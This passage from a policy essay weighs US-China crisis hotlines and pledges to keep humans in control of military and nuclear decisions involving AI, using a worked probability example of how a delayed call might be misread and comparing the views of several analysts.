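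Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes this pattern to how the Chinese system makes decisions. She says nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", and junior officers have no authority to act first. Her explanation fits 2001 well, but in 2023 Beijing also had a political reason. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the shooting down had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. Faster equipment would not have helped, because Beijing refused the call to send a message.

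Delay matters more for AI incidents, since an automated exchange in cyberspace could be over before a committee met. A channel that fails can even do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose Chinese software disrupts an American warning network, and US officers think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect that China would call within an hour after 80 percent of accidents, and that it would make the same call as a deception in 40 percent of deliberate attacks. If the call comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

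(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

If no call comes, it rises to

(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Now suppose China's officers can rarely get permission within an hour, so they call after only 10 percent of accidents and 5 percent of attacks. Silence is then almost no evidence of an attack, and the true chance of a deliberate attack after an hour without a call is about 51 percent. The danger is that the Americans might believe the first set of figures when the second is correct, and so treat an ordinary bureaucratic delay as strong evidence of an attack.

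Two changes would help. Leaders could approve a short message in advance, for example that an operation was unintended and is under investigation, and let a duty officer send it. The two sides could also make unannounced test calls and record how long the other takes to answer, so that each learns how long a delay should worry it. A deliberate attacker could still lie, which is why even the good call in the example lowers the probability only to a third.

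### What an unverified pledge is worth

Lonergan treats these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which succeed if they make accidental escalation less likely. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. On her view, the channel's lack of verification is not a defect, because each side can see for itself whether the other answers.

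The argument is weaker for the pledge of human control, which produces no calls or meetings to count. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the two countries' agreement to involve humans in major military operations, AsiaOne reported. If keeping humans involved puts neither side at a disadvantage, both will probably do it. But if a promise requires no sacrifice, a government planning to break it would make it too, so a rival learns very little from the promise alone.

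Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient", and he does not want to rely on national policies that the next government can change. He wants the nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or ideally a binding agreement, to technical "firebreaks" that stop software from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI would not choose nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war. He also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time.

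Most of this would bind the parts of the process that the Lima sentence leaves open, but it would be hard to get. The United States and Russia voted against a UN resolution that only recommended published policies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). A rival also could not see whether a firebreak was in place, and Kimball's independent audits would help only if the rival trusted the auditors.

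A third group fears that an unverified pledge is worse than none. Saltini and Pan warned soon after Lima that the pledge could create an illusion of safety. This would require someone to become less careful because of it. A legislator might stop asking about warning software, or a commander might cite the pledge instead of testing whether officers catch a machine's mistakes.

So far there is little sign that the pledge has caused complacency. Congress passed its own provision about a month after the Lima meeting, and researchers have criticised the pledge ever since. Complacency could still exist in private, but people who argue that the pledge causes it should be able to point to a test or safeguard that somebody dropped because the pledge seemed to make it unnecessary.

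Kimball's position has better support. American commanders have described a growing role for AI while repeating the promise of human control, which suggests that the promise does not limit the uses he worries about. His argument would benefit most from a case in which specific wording changed a decision, such as a contract that the Pentagon rewrote to comply with section 1638. Without one, a sceptic can reply that governments would ignore a longer text just as easily.

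Lonergan's view depends on events that haven't happened yet. An alert that arrived before the victim had found the problem, and that kept forces at their normal level of readiness, would be strong evidence for it. So would a channel that stayed open through a dispute over Taiwan, given that China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales in 2024. The two governments could learn something before any accident by making unannounced test calls. If duty officers in Beijing and Washington answered nine out of ten calls within ten minutes, and kept doing so during the next dispute, the doubts from 2023 would be much harder to sustain.
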